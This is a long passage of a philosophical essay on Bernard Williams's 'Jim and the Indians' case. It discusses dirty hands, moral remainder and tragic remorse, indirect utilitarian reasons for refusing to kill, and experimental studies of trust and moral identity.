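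One reader replied in the comments on Chappell's post that Jim acts equally wrongly whether or not his plan works. Chappell agreed that this might be true, but said the argument is about which outcome we should prefer. A second reader accepted constraints but still ranked the outcome in which Jim kills above the one in which five people die. On this view, an act can be wrong and still have the better result. Chappell conceded that the argument does not apply to this view, but asked why Jim should care about wrongness if everyone is right to hope he does the wrong thing.

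On the agent-relative answer, Jim and the onlookers can use different numbers. Suppose that, from Jim's standpoint, his own killing has a badness of 8 and every other killing has a badness of 1. The total badness is then 5 if he refuses, 8 if he kills successfully, and 13 if he kills in vain. Jim should refuse, but if he does kill, succeeding is still better than failing by the full 5. Step 3 fails for him because one of the six killings is his own.

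An onlooker, however, will count one killing if Jim kills and five if he refuses, so she should hope that he kills. This position is uncomfortable but may not be absurd. The relatives of the five may hope that Jim will act and still have no right to ask him to. It is harder to understand a neutral onlooker who hopes for the killing and then condemns Jim for it.

A defender who relies on the victim's complaint can give a different answer. While the sixth person is alive, an onlooker can take his side, because his life is not Jim's to use. Once he is dead, she can only hope that the five survive, and she can hope for that wholeheartedly. These attitudes conflict only if she has to rank every outcome on a single scale. The defender rejects that scale and so takes the other option Scheffler left open, which is to say that ordinary goal-directed rationality has limits. This is a serious drawback,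 since we normally expect people to be able to rank their preferences.

Setiya's principle also applies to the captain's offer. If it would be wrong for Jim to shoot the prisoner, the villagers should not want him to. But they are begging him to, their own lives or their neighbours' depend on it, and it would be outrageous to tell them they ought to hope he refuses. If they are right to want him to shoot, and Setiya is right about what we should want, no constraint forbids the shooting.

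## Dirty hands: killing and remaining answerable for it

Suppose the villagers persuade Jim to shoot one prisoner, and the other nineteen go home. If shooting was right, Jim may have nothing to answer for. But he has always hated killing, and he has just killed a man who had done nothing to deserve it. It would be disturbing if he went straight back to collecting plants, as though he had done the villagers an ordinary favor.

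His moral identity might therefore matter even if it does not give him enough reason to refuse. Some philosophers think a person who does the right thing can still have a wrong to regret or make amends for, which they call a *moral remainder*. Others think this is confused, and that a person who has chosen correctly has only bad memories to deal with.

### Sacrificing one's integrity for others

Jim might say that he gave up his integrity to save nineteen people. In the article on war that rejects moral purity as the basis of the prohibition on murder, Nagel also argues that nobody can justifiably make such a sacrifice:

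1. A person sacrifices his moral integrity only if he does something unjustified.
2. If the cause is good enough to justify the act, the act is not unjustified.
3. So a person who acts justifiably for a good cause keeps his integrity.

If Jim ought to shoot, he keeps his integrity by shooting, as he does on Ashford's account. Nagel adds that utilitarianism also requires people to do whatever keeps them morally pure, because on any moral theory people stay pure by doing what is right.

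But Nagel writes that in extreme circumstances someone may have to do something terrible, and that even then "It does not become all right." Both claims can be true if the terrible act is necessary but not justified. Nagel calls such a situation a moral blind alley. For example, a man who has become engaged to two women will wrong one of them whatever he does. He is to blame for his situation, but Nagel suspects that the world, or other people, can put an innocent person in a moral blind alley too. This conflicts with the principle that people can always do what they ought to do, and Nagel is willing to give up that principle.

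The argument also depends on what "justified" means. Suppose a woman takes a stranger's boat without asking, rescues a drowning child and wrecks the boat on the way back. She had no better option, so in one sense she was justified, but the owner can still hold her answerable for the boat. If Jim's act is justified only in this sense, he did not betray his principles by choosing it, but the man he shot may still have a complaint against him.

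### The politician and the bombs

In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer developed Nagel's problem into an account of what he called *dirty hands*. Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. The politician travels to the colony's capital to negotiate, but rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within a day. The authorities have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are, and they ask the politician to authorise torture. He believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he orders it anyway to save the people in the buildings.

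Walzer thinks the politician who orders torture does what he should and also commits a moral crime. He would fail the people he is responsible for if he refused, but if he saw nothing wrong with torture, we would fear what he might order next. We therefore want a leader who gives the order and knows he is guilty. Walzer writes of this politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him".

A utilitarian can welcome this man's guilty feelings, because they will make him reluctant to order torture again. Walzer replies that someone who accepts this explanation will find it hard to keep feeling guilty, since it gives him no reason to think he *is* guilty.

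Walzer illustrates the difference with firing squads. Armies sometimes load some rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, this is a kindness to the soldiers. But suppose one of them believes the condemned man is innocent and takes part anyway for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, he cannot have held that belief very seriously.

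The same test would work on Jim. Suppose the captain gives Jim and a companion rifles, one loaded with a blank, without saying which, and tells them to fire together. If this settles Jim's doubts, he was mainly worried about knowing himself to be a killer. If he thinks that shooting would wrong the prisoner, the blank would not help, because he would be joining in the killing whichever rifle he held.

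Walzer later set a much stricter condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes him as saying that dirty hands are permissible only when a whole community's survival is at stake. Neither the case of the hidden bombs nor that of the twenty villagers would meet this condition. But Walzer was writing about war, and Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, report an interview in which he agreed that the threshold is lower in civilian life.

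Jim differs from the politician in two ways. First, he never asked for power, and Walzer says we can learn nothing from the examples in his own paper about people who fall into such a dilemma by accident. Walzer thinks private citizens probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. That would be a reason for Jim to stay out of politics, but it is little help once he is standing in the square. Second, the captured rebel does not ask to be tortured, whereas Jim's victim may have begged him to accept the offer. If he did, it is harder to say what Jim's crime was.

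### Whether any wrong remains

The philosopher Kai Nielsen denied that there was a crime in either case. His *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) takes up Walzer's question of whether people who do horrible things to avoid worse ones are guilty of moral crimes. Primoratz (2007), in *Politics and Morality*, reports that Nielsen dismissed talk of doing wrong in order to do right as "paradox-mongering". On Nielsen's view, the politician faces two evils and should choose the lesser. He may well feel guilty afterwards, but that does not make him guilty.

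Nielsen did not need utilitarianism for this. He held only that we can never say in advance that the consequences of any kind of act will be irrelevant to whether it is right. Many people who believe in constraints could accept that. An army surgeon who amputates a leg without anaesthetic may hear the screams for years, even though he has done nothing wrong. Nielsen would presumably say the same of Jim.

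However, the surgeon cuts off the leg for the patient's own sake. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, points out that the justification for killing one person to save several comes from the people saved and has nothing to do with the right of the person killed. That right remains after the killing. On her view, the killer has acted permissibly but infringed that person's right, and may owe an apology and some form of repair.

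Some philosophers answer that the victim never had such a right. If people have only a right not to be killed *without sufficient justification*, a justified killing infringes no right. Eggert objects that rights then can't help us decide whether a killing is permissible, because we would have to decide that before we could say whether the victim had a right against it. Yet we normally think we have to consider a person's rights in making that decision.

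Eggert's account also removes the apparent contradiction. Calling the act "right" means that Jim should do it, and calling it "wrong" means that somebody has a claim against him for having done it. Nielsen could accept this and still think that "crime" and "guilt" don't fit a debt like the one the woman owes the boat's owner.

Garrett Cullity, whose view Primoratz also summarises, takes a position in between. If someone has to break a moral rule through no fault of his own, he can justify his action to the people he harms. He has therefore not wronged them, and should feel regret but not remorse. If he got himself into the situation, he cannot justify having done so to them, and remorse is appropriate too. Jim arrived in the town by accident, so on this view he should feel only regret.

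That is plausible for the captain's prisoner, who was about to die anyway and had a good chance of living because Jim accepted. But suppose that killing the sixth person would save five thousand people instead of five, and that this is enough to make the killing right. Jim could be entirely blameless for the murderers' plans and still be unable to justify the killing to the sixth person, so the case for a remainder is much stronger there.

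### Agent-regret and tragic remorse

Williams thought the choice between guilt and innocence left out an important response. His example was a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident will regret it, but the driver will feel something different, because he hit the child. Williams called this *agent-regret*. We try to talk the driver out of blaming himself, but we would have doubts about him if we succeeded too easily.

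Unlike ordinary guilt, agent-regret does not imply that the person did anything wrong. Williams wrote that in the story of a life there is "an authority exercised by what one has done", and not only by what one did intentionally. Sussman (2014) explains that, for Williams, agent-regret looks irrational because a widespread picture of morality allows people only full remorse for their own acts or the regret of a bystander.

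The case of the American major who approved the faulty battery seems a clear one of agent-regret. Jim's is not, because he chose to fire at a man he knew to be innocent. In *Tragic-Remorse* (2005), the political theorist Stephen de Wijze argues that a justified act can leave a moral stain, and that people in such a position need a further emotion, tragic remorse, which combines remorse for the violation with recognition of the circumstances that made it necessary. Someone who feels ordinary guilt normally wishes he had acted differently, but Jim could feel tragic remorse for what he did to the man and still believe he would have to do it again.

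De Wijze thinks this remorse is fitting only when other people's evil has forced the choice. If Jim killed the man blocking the way out of the flooded cave, he would not have dirty hands in this sense, because nobody was to blame for the flood. Christina Nick, de Wijze's co-author on the history of the debate, thinks violating a core moral value is enough. She seems to be right, because the man in the cave would lose as much as the prisoner, and Jim would have as much reason to be sorry for killing him.

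In *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (2022), de Wijze offers tragic remorse as evidence that some justified acts are still wrong. He thinks the theoretical arguments on both sides are inconclusive, so we should decide by looking at the experience of people who have made such choices. But people also feel guilty for surviving a shipwreck in which others drowned, even though they harmed no one. Eggert, who sides with de Wijze, accepts that such emotions can be mistaken. The victim's complaint is better evidence, because it does not depend on how the killer feels.

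### The unthinkable

Lisa Tessman, a moral philosopher, explains the remainder by distinguishing between two kinds of moral requirement. De Wijze gives the example of a father who breaks a promise to take his child to the park because he has to look after someone who is very ill. He can make it up to the child with a walk and an ice cream another day, so the promise was *negotiable*. A requirement is *non-negotiable* if nothing could replace or make up for what is lost when someone breaks it. Tessman thinks such a requirement still binds people who cannot meet it. De Wijze borrows a comparison with chess, where the rule that a player must get his king out of check still applies in checkmate, even though he can't follow it.

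According to Tessman, people recognize that a requirement is non-negotiable by finding it *unthinkable* to break, not by reasoning. Frankfurt used this word for acts that a person cannot bring himself to will, but people sometimes do the acts Tessman calls unthinkable. She holds that what is unthinkable about murder or torture is being the person who commits it. Only someone asking "What ought I to do?" can see this. If he asks "What ought to happen?", nothing is unthinkable, because he is only looking for the best outcome.

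On her account, people get dirty hands when they ask both questions, get conflicting answers, and act on the second. Her example is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi tells Sophie that both her children will die unless she chooses one to live. If Sophie just picks one, she fails the other child terribly, but she does not have dirty hands. Her hands are dirty if she chooses her son because he is older and more likely to survive, since she is then deciding as an administrator would and not only as a mother.

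Ordinary guilt assumes that the person could have avoided doing wrong, but on Tessman's account, Sophie could not. *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes people in this position as "neither simply culpable nor simply innocent".

This account of the remainder comes closest to what Jim means when he says he will not be a killer of innocents. It explains how he could find the thought of being that person unbearable, shoot anyway, and be right to think afterwards that he had failed the man he shot. But it does little to help him decide, because the lives of the nineteen are irreplaceable too. If he is required to save them, he also breaks a non-negotiable requirement by refusing.

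Dirty hands theorists disagree about whether refusing keeps a person's hands clean. Walzer thinks that a politician who will not order torture keeps his hands clean but fails in his duty. If he is right, Jim can keep his hands clean by refusing to kill, but he fails the nineteen people he could have saved. Nick thinks that people who face such a choice cannot keep their hands clean, because they will violate an important value whatever they do. On her view, Jim cannot use clean hands as a reason to refuse.

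Tessman also thinks that no one can intelligibly weigh the answers to her two questions against each other. She compares it to asking whether chocolate is objectively better than vanilla or whether I prefer vanilla. This seems too strong. Nearly everyone would refuse to kill an innocent person to save a stranger from a broken arm, and most would accept killing one to save a large city. We could not be so confident about these cases if we had no way of comparing what we would do to one person with what would happen to others, though it is hard to say where the line between the two cases falls.

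### What Jim owes the family

After the shooting, Jim is literally a killer of an innocent man. But the phrase "killer of innocents" also suggests a settled way of acting. We would not call a woman a liar because she once lied to the police to hide a refugee. Jim has killed once, with horror, at the request of the people he might have killed. He should not deny what he did, but he need not accept a description that would fit a hired gunman equally well.

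Jim does owe the dead man's family an account of the killing. De Wijze says that tragic remorse moves people to justify themselves to those they have harmed and to repair what they can. It would be cowardly of Jim to leave town without seeing the man's widow, if she is willing to see him. She may want to know why he chose her husband. If he drew lots, he can tell her that every prisoner had the same chance of being chosen. If he chose the man who looked weakest, or the one who was not looking at him, she has a further complaint against him.

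It is less clear that Jim owes the widow money. If compensation should cover what the shooting took from her, the amount is very small, because her husband would have died within minutes anyway. The captain owes her far more than Jim does, and the nineteen survivors may feel they owe her something too. The sixth person's family could ask for much more, since they would have had him for decades. But Jim can reasonably offer the widow help without calculating her loss, just as the lorry driver might offer to pay for the funeral.

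She may tell him there is nothing to forgive. If she thinks there is, she does not have to choose between condemning him and excusing him. Nick and de Wijze describe Cristina Roadevin's proposal for *no-fault forgiveness*, which expresses disapproval of the wrong and recognises the good the person did.

Walzer wanted something more public, and thought that a politician with dirty hands should face a definite penalty. He was attracted by Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists accept execution as the penalty for killing. In a paper that Primoratz summarises, Neil Levy objects that such a politician does not deserve punishment, since he did what he should have done. Punishing him would also discourage others from doing it when they should. Levy's objection is hard to answer in Jim's case, because the villagers could not decently beg him to shoot and then put him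 on trial for it.

Walzer also wanted a fixed penalty because nobody can check whether a politician who decides for himself how much to suffer is sincere, and he suspected some "suffering servants" of masochism or hypocrisy. Jim's remorse could have the same faults. If he spends the evening telling the widow how terrible the day has been for him, he has made her husband's death about himself. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, questions the general assumption that politicians with dirty hands must suffer at all. Jim could meet his obligations to the family without being tormented, though it would be strange if he felt nothing.

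### Remorse before the act

If Jim expects to feel remorse, he might take this as a reason not to shoot. If the reason is only that he would suffer, it counts for little against nineteen lives. But he might also take his expected remorse as evidence that shooting is wrong. It is often sensible to reason this way. For example, a father who is about to read his daughter's diary, and knows he would be ashamed afterwards, should probably leave it closed.

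The inference is much weaker if dirty hands are possible, meaning that people can feel fitting remorse after doing exactly what they ought to have done. Remorse would then follow some acts that Jim should perform as well as some that he should avoid, so he cannot tell from remorse alone whether he should perform this one. He can probably expect to feel remorse if he refuses, too.

Jim also cannot add it to the wrong he would do to the prisoner, just as he could not add the thought of being a wrongdoer. Michael Stocker, whose account de Wijze adopts, says that the wrong in a dirty hands case counts twice. It counts once when we work out whether the act is best overall, and again on its own, as something that still counts against the act and the person who did it. Only the first count helps Jim decide what to do.

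Expecting remorse can still change how Jim decides. Walzer values a politician's scruples partly because a man who has them will look hard for another way, and Nick (2019) argues that tragic remorse helps people understand what a situation morally requires of them. If Jim expected to feel nothing, he might accept at once and shoot whoever was nearest. Knowing that he will have to face the widow makes him more likely to ask the captain to let all twenty go, to make sure the captain means to keep his word, and to find out whether any prisoner would volunteer.

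## Utilitarian reasons for being someone who will not kill

A utilitarian can agree with Walzer that a politician's scruples are useful, and go much further. He can want nearly everybody to find killing innocent people unthinkable, because fewer people will then die. On this view, he calculates what sort of people it would be best to have, rather than weighing Jim's moral identity against the nineteen lives.

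### Right acts and good characters

R. M. Hare gave the best-known version of this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as not killing the innocent, which they have learned so thoroughly that they feel terrible about breaking one. At the *critical* level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles are best to have and what to do when two conflict. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no biases could always think at the critical level. Human beings are short of time and prone to deceiving themselves, so Hare thought they should mostly stay at the intuitive level.

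Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, separates the test of a right act from the method of choosing one. A consequentialist can believe that the right act is whichever would do the most good, and still deny that people should always decide by trying to work out which act that is. For example, a timid employee who deserves a raise may know that he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking. He does better if he just asks. Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to leading the life that does the most good, and adopts whatever habits of thought lead to it.

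These habits will sometimes lead him to act wrongly by his own standard, even knowingly. Railton imagines a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart for work and meet every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He knows he would do more good by sending the fare to a charity to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But to be someone who would have sent the money, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. If so, Juan should have the character that leads him to take the trip.

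Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, makes a parallel point about self-interest. Kate is a writer who wants above all for her books to be good, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. On those days she does what is worse for her. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring, which would be worse still. So she has good reason to keep a desire that regularly leads her to act against her interests. Parfit thinks the same can happen in morality, and calls acting wrongly from the best motives *blameless wrongdoing*.

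A utilitarian can defend being someone who refuses to kill one person to save five, but only if people who refuse save lives overall. They might do so by avoiding mistakes, earning trust or discouraging threats.

### Mistakes about when killing saves lives

People who believe that they must kill an innocent person for the greater good are often frightened, angry or ambitious, or have listened to someone who is. Many of them are wrong. Suppose there are 200 situations in which killing one person seems to be the only way to save five, but it really is in only one in twenty, or ten altogether. In the other 190, the five are in no danger. (Nobody knows the true proportion.)

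Someone who killed in all 200 cases would kill 200 people and save fifty, while someone who always refused would kill nobody and let the fifty die. Always refusing therefore results in 150 fewer deaths, although the refuser makes a terrible mistake in each of the ten real cases.

An obvious alternative is to investigate first and kill only if the case seems real. Suppose a careful investigator recognises nine of the ten real cases. The result then depends on how often he mistakes a false case for a real one:

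| Policy | People killed | People left to die | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always kill | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Investigate, and misjudge one false case in five | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| Investigate, and misjudge one false case in ten | 28 | 5 | 33 |

Even if an investigator is right about four-fifths of the false cases, slightly more people die than if he had always refused to kill. False cases are so common that the fifth he gets wrong outnumber the real cases. With better judgment he would save lives, but people who are considering a killing are badly placed to know how good their judgment is.

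This argument supports a reluctance to kill that gives way when enough lives are at stake, not a refusal whatever the stakes. Railton points out that we have to count how much good or harm each act does, not only how often people act rightly. If each real case involved a hundred lives instead of five, always refusing would lead to a thousand deaths and always killing would lead to 200. However, people also exaggerate the stakes. A dictator who wants his followers to kill will tell them that they are saving millions.

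J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams, dismissed this kind of firmness as "rule worship". If we have a rule because it makes people better off, he asked, why follow it when we know that breaking it would do more good? He accepted rules of thumb, mainly as a way to save time. His objection is a good one when the person really does know that breaking the rule would do more good. But someone who is mistaken about a killing usually thinks he knows too, and a rule he drops whenever he feels certain will not stop him.

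Jim has much less to fear from mistakes. Williams notes in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* that if Jim shoots and the captain breaks his word, the same twenty people die as if he had refused. Shooting adds a death only if the captain is bluffing and would have let everyone go. Suppose twenty captains made such offers, and only one was serious while the others were bluffing. Jim would shoot twenty people if he always accepted, and the serious captain would kill twenty if Jim always refused, so Jim does no worse by shooting even when the chance that a captain is serious is as low as one in twenty.

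### Trust and other people's insight into motives

A firm refusal to kill can also be useful because other people know about it. Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He promises a stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he can pay only once he gets there. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will only cost him money, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and drives off without him. Parfit would have been better off if he were someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

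*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay on a forum for people who try to do as much good as they can, applies the idea to killing. In its example, you need an operation in a city short of organs for transplant, and you can choose between two excellent surgeons. Andrew would never kill a patient for his organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob would never do it either, but only because he thinks someone would probably find out, which would damage his own reputation and that of consequentialism. Most people would presumably choose Andrew. Bob might conclude that nobody will find out this time, and it would be worse if he were right.

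If Bob wants patients, he has a consequentialist reason to become more like Andrew. One reader of the essay asked why Bob shouldn't pretend. Another replied that people talk openly about their moral views and are fairly good at reading each other, so Bob may be unable to pass for Andrew without becoming like him. Even if patients can tell the two surgeons apart only slightly better than by guessing, Bob will lose some of them.

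The essay adds that the change has to be more or less irrevocable, since nobody would be reassured by an aversion to murder that Bob could switch off when he saw a good enough reason. It says little about how he could make this change. As a reader pointed out, seeing that a belief would be useful does not make anyone believe it. The argument may be more helpful to people who already have Andrew's horror of killing and wonder whether to try to get rid of it.

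### Experiments on trust

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people put more trust in those who reject this kind of killing. They mostly used a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. In the first study, 195 Americans read two other people's answers, each with a short reason. The participants rated the person who would not push as much more trustworthy than the one who would, by a little over one standard deviation.

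The researchers then used a *trust game*. One player receives some money and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return, so the first player gains only if the partner is fair. In a hypothetical version with 219 participants, people sent 63 per cent of their money to the partner who would not push and 40 per cent to the one who would. These participants had compared both partners and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Another 144 people therefore played with only one partner each, for real money. They sent 59 per cent to a partner who would not push and 40 per cent to one who would, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. In a larger repeat of this experiment, the difference was 0.31 standard deviations.

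The preference was weaker when the case involved dropping the stranger through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. In the larger study, some participants read about diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker instead of five. They sent about as much money to a partner who would divert it as to one who would not, and 64 per cent said they would rather play with the partner who would.

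The last study is the most relevant to Jim. In it, a wounded soldier is caught in a trap, and the enemy will torture him to death if his commander leaves him there alive. Some of the 454 participants read that the soldier begged the commander to kill him, and the others read that he begged not to be killed. In both cases, participants rated partners who would do what the soldier asked as more moral and trustworthy, and sent them more money. They did not expect significantly more money back from these partners, so the evidence of trust is mixed. But if people mainly distrust those who override the victim's wishes, Jim would earn little trust by refusing prisoners who are begging him to accept.

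Later research has complicated the main result. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that people mostly trust those who agree with them. Their 930 participants read versions of a story in which gas is leaking into a hospital room full of patients, and a doctor can vent it into a room holding one soldier. They had ten credits to share in each game. Those who would sacrifice the soldier gave about 2.7 credits more to a partner who agreed with them than to one who did not, while those who would spare him gave about 1.5 credits more to one who agreed.

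Most participants would have sacrificed the soldier, so overall they trusted utilitarian partners *more*. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers relied too heavily on cases in which most people reject the killing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in most of the first experiments the minority who would push the stranger did not clearly prefer partners who agreed with them. The newer study has its own weaknesses, including its use of a single story and the exclusion of a third of the original sample, mostly for failing a comprehension question. (The researchers got the same main result when they included everyone.)

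People who reject the killing may not deserve the extra trust they receive. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma...*, found that these people were no more trustworthy than others when deciding how much money to return. This limits how much good the trust does. Someone who gets undeserved trust gains from it, but a utilitarian counts everyone, and the money might otherwise have gone to somebody just as honest.

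The surgeons provide a better argument than the trust games do. A patient can choose Andrew because she believes his refusal to kill will keep him from killing her, without also assuming that he is more honest about money.

### Threats

Parfit describes a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after a book on strategy by the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all once he has the gold inside, since they could identify his car. The man has a drug that makes people wildly irrational for a short time. He drinks it and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. The robber can no longer get anything by threatening him and has good reason to flee.

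Someone who will not kill innocents can get similar protection without going mad. Suppose a gang wants a nurse to poison a witness. If its members know that she always does whatever saves the most lives, they can get her to do it by threatening to kill enough other people. But the threat won't work if they know that she would never poison anyone, so they may not bother to make it.

Williams made a related point in Smart and Williams about conflicts between groups. A utilitarian must always take the least bad step that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can raise the stakes, which forces the utilitarian to take a worse step, and so on until both sides have done terrible things. Williams concluded that people need a firm disposition to do less than the calculation demands, though he did not mean that they should be pacifists with a fixed limit.

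A refusal to kill deters threats only if the people making them know about it in advance and care about getting what they ask for. A gang that learns too late what the nurse is like may carry out its threat anyway to protect its reputation. A known refusal can also endanger people. If an army never fires when civilians are in the way, its enemies have a reason to hide among them. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger. Jim would not discourage any threats by refusing, since the captain has nothing to gain from his answer.

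### Williams's objection to the indirect approach

If a firm refusal to kill saves lives overall, a utilitarian should want people to have it. Williams thought this would put the utilitarian in an awkward position. In the essay on self-indulgence, he argues that nobody can wholeheartedly have this disposition and also set it aside whenever the calculation requires. How we think is part of our character, so someone who is always looking for occasions when he ought to kill does not find killing unthinkable.

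Utilitarians sometimes compare moral feelings like Jim's to the guilt of a lapsed Catholic who misses Mass. Williams replied that the lapsed Catholic wants to be rid of this guilt. But Jim stands by his horror of killing, and the utilitarian who approves of his character wants him to keep it.

A person with this horror will sometimes refuse to kill when killing would be best, and the utilitarian has to call the refusal wrong. Williams asked what the utilitarian could mean by "wrong". It cannot mean that the person would have acted differently if he had deliberated better, because he deliberated as someone with his character does, and it is good that he has that character. Nor can it mean that we should bring up children to avoid the same mistake. The utilitarian ends up wanting people who will sometimes "give the wrong answer" when they ask themselves what is right.

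In his book with Smart, Williams suggested that the world might go best if hardly anyone thought like a utilitarian. In that case, he wrote, "utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene", and what remained would not be worth calling utilitarianism.

Railton answers that whether a moral theory is true is a different question from whether people should use it to make decisions. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly whenever people fail to think like followers of Kant. Consequentialists would then have an excellent reason, based on consequences, to become Kantians. In a more ordinary case, people with insomnia do better if they stop thinking about falling asleep, even though sleep is still their goal.

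On his view, calling an act wrong means that the person had a better option. The act may still have had some merit, and whether to blame the person is a separate question. The word is still useful because we can use it to identify where a good disposition leads to more deaths and to decide whether we should change that disposition. Medical students, for example, have to overcome a horror of cutting into people that does the rest of us no harm. If offers like the captain's became common, a utilitarian might want to prepare people for them similarly.

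I think this answers the charge that the view is incoherent, but it is less clear that the person it recommends has the right attitude. Railton's Juan would try to lead a different sort of life if he thought his marriage was not morally defensible. Cocking and Oakley object in *Indirect Consequentialism, Friendship, and the Problem of Alienation* (1995) that the dispositions governing a consequentialist's friendships make those friendships a problem even if he never thinks about the greater good when he is with his friends. Similarly, a sophisticated consequentialist might have a sincere horror of killing, but he would try to lose it if having it stopped saving lives.

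This seems worse in a friend than in someone who refuses to kill. We want our friends to care about *us*, whereas a man who hates killing because of what it does to people has some reason to give up his hatred if it costs more lives than it saves. But the sixth victim could still complain, because a utilitarian's explanation of why it is useful for Jim to leave him alone depends on what happens to everybody else and includes almost nothing about what Jim would be doing to *him*.

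### What remains for Jim

Williams's story leaves no doubt about what the captain will do. Suppose also that nobody outside the town will ever hear about Jim's choice. Then Jim is not mistaken about what the captain will do, he has no reputation to protect, and his refusal would not discourage future threats, so a utilitarian has to say that he should shoot.

If Jim's horror of killing prevents him from doing it, a utilitarian can regret his refusal and still be glad that there are people like him. But Jim cannot use this as a reason to refuse. Once he considers how useful it is that people like him refuse, he is thinking as a utilitarian and must also consider the twenty people against the wall. The robbery case shows why the usefulness of his character doesn't settle whether he is right to refuse. The father was right to take the drug and to stay drugged while the robber was in the house,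 but what he did under its influence was still irrational.

Railton mentions one possible exception. A single exceptional act might destroy a person's good disposition altogether, and its effects would then include everything he did afterwards. If shooting turned Jim into a man who killed easily, that would count against it. But he would have to cause about nineteen more deaths to cancel out the lives he had saved.

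The most useful character also probably would not lead Jim to refuse. Railton warns that finely adjusted dispositions are hard to acquire and can still mislead people. But it does not take much refinement to distinguish killing someone who would otherwise live from killing someone who is about to die anyway and is asking you to act. In the soldier study, 88 per cent of those who read that the soldier wanted to die thought it right to kill him. People can apparently make this exception without becoming dangerous to anybody else, so a surgeon who would accept the captain's offer is no threat to a patient who expects to recover.

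A person who could be killed to save five others has most to fear from people who would kill him on the strength of a calculation. In real life, a utilitarian has good reason to want them to refuse. The utilitarian still has to call the refusal wrong if the killing would certainly save five people and nobody would ever know. But outside a philosophical example, nobody can guarantee that the facts are as they seem, so a man who finds himself certain that he must secretly kill a healthy person to save five others has good reason to suspect that he has made a mistake.

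## What experiments show about moral self-image and the choice to kill

A critic who suspects that people refuse to kill out of vanity is making a claim about their motives, which a utilitarian who is simply glad that most people refuse can ignore. People may refuse for the victim's sake, because they recoil from the act, or because of how they would look to others or to themselves. Jim might not be able to tell these motives apart by introspection, so psychologists' experiments are worth considering.

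Researchers cannot ethically run experiments in which people kill each other, so the evidence on refusal comes from imaginary killings, pretend violence, and real choices about electric shocks or small sums of money. The combat studies involve real deaths, but the researchers measured how killing affected soldiers, not why anyone refused to kill.

### Measuring moral identity

Most researchers measure moral identity with a questionnaire that Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published in 2002. *Out of Control!?*, an experiment on self-control, reproduces its instructions. People read nine words: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. They picture someone with these traits, who may or may not be like them, and then rate ten statements. Five statements measure *internalization*, or how important having the traits is to them. The other five measure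 *symbolization*, or how much they show the traits to others, for instance through their hobbies or the clubs they join.

This roughly separates people who care about being good from people who care about being seen to be good, but it does not separate Williams's first-order motives from reflexive ones. One of the internalization statements is that it would make me feel good to be a person with these characteristics, and someone could agree with that out of concern for others or out of vanity.

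Moral self-image needs a different measure. *The Moral Self-Image Scale* uses the same nine traits, but people rate how far they fall short of, or exceed, the person they want to be. A man who cares a lot about honesty but thinks he lies too often would have a strong moral identity and a poor moral self-image.

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which means that moral identity can account for about 5 per cent of the differences in behaviour (0.22 squared). The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports. Moral identity predicted behaviour no better than other psychological measures did. According to *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?*, both parts of Aquino and Reed's scale predicted how much volunteering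 people reported in their original studies, but only internalization predicted whether people actually donated.

Moral identity may be more closely related to feelings than to conduct. In *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019) found that moral identity had a correlation of 0.38 with the moral emotions people say they typically have and 0.24 with those they felt at a particular moment.

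Jim cannot work out what to do from any of the nine traits. A kind and compassionate man might shoot to save the nineteen, or refuse because of what he would be doing to the one. If Jim scores high, we can expect him to find the choice hard, but we cannot predict that he will refuse.

### Two inclinations behind one answer

Psychologists usually study such choices with cases like the crying baby, in which soldiers are hunting for a group of people in hiding and someone must decide whether to smother a baby whose cries will give them all away. Researchers used to count how often people approved of the killing and call the total a utilitarian score. But a person may approve because he cares about the group or because he cares little about the baby.

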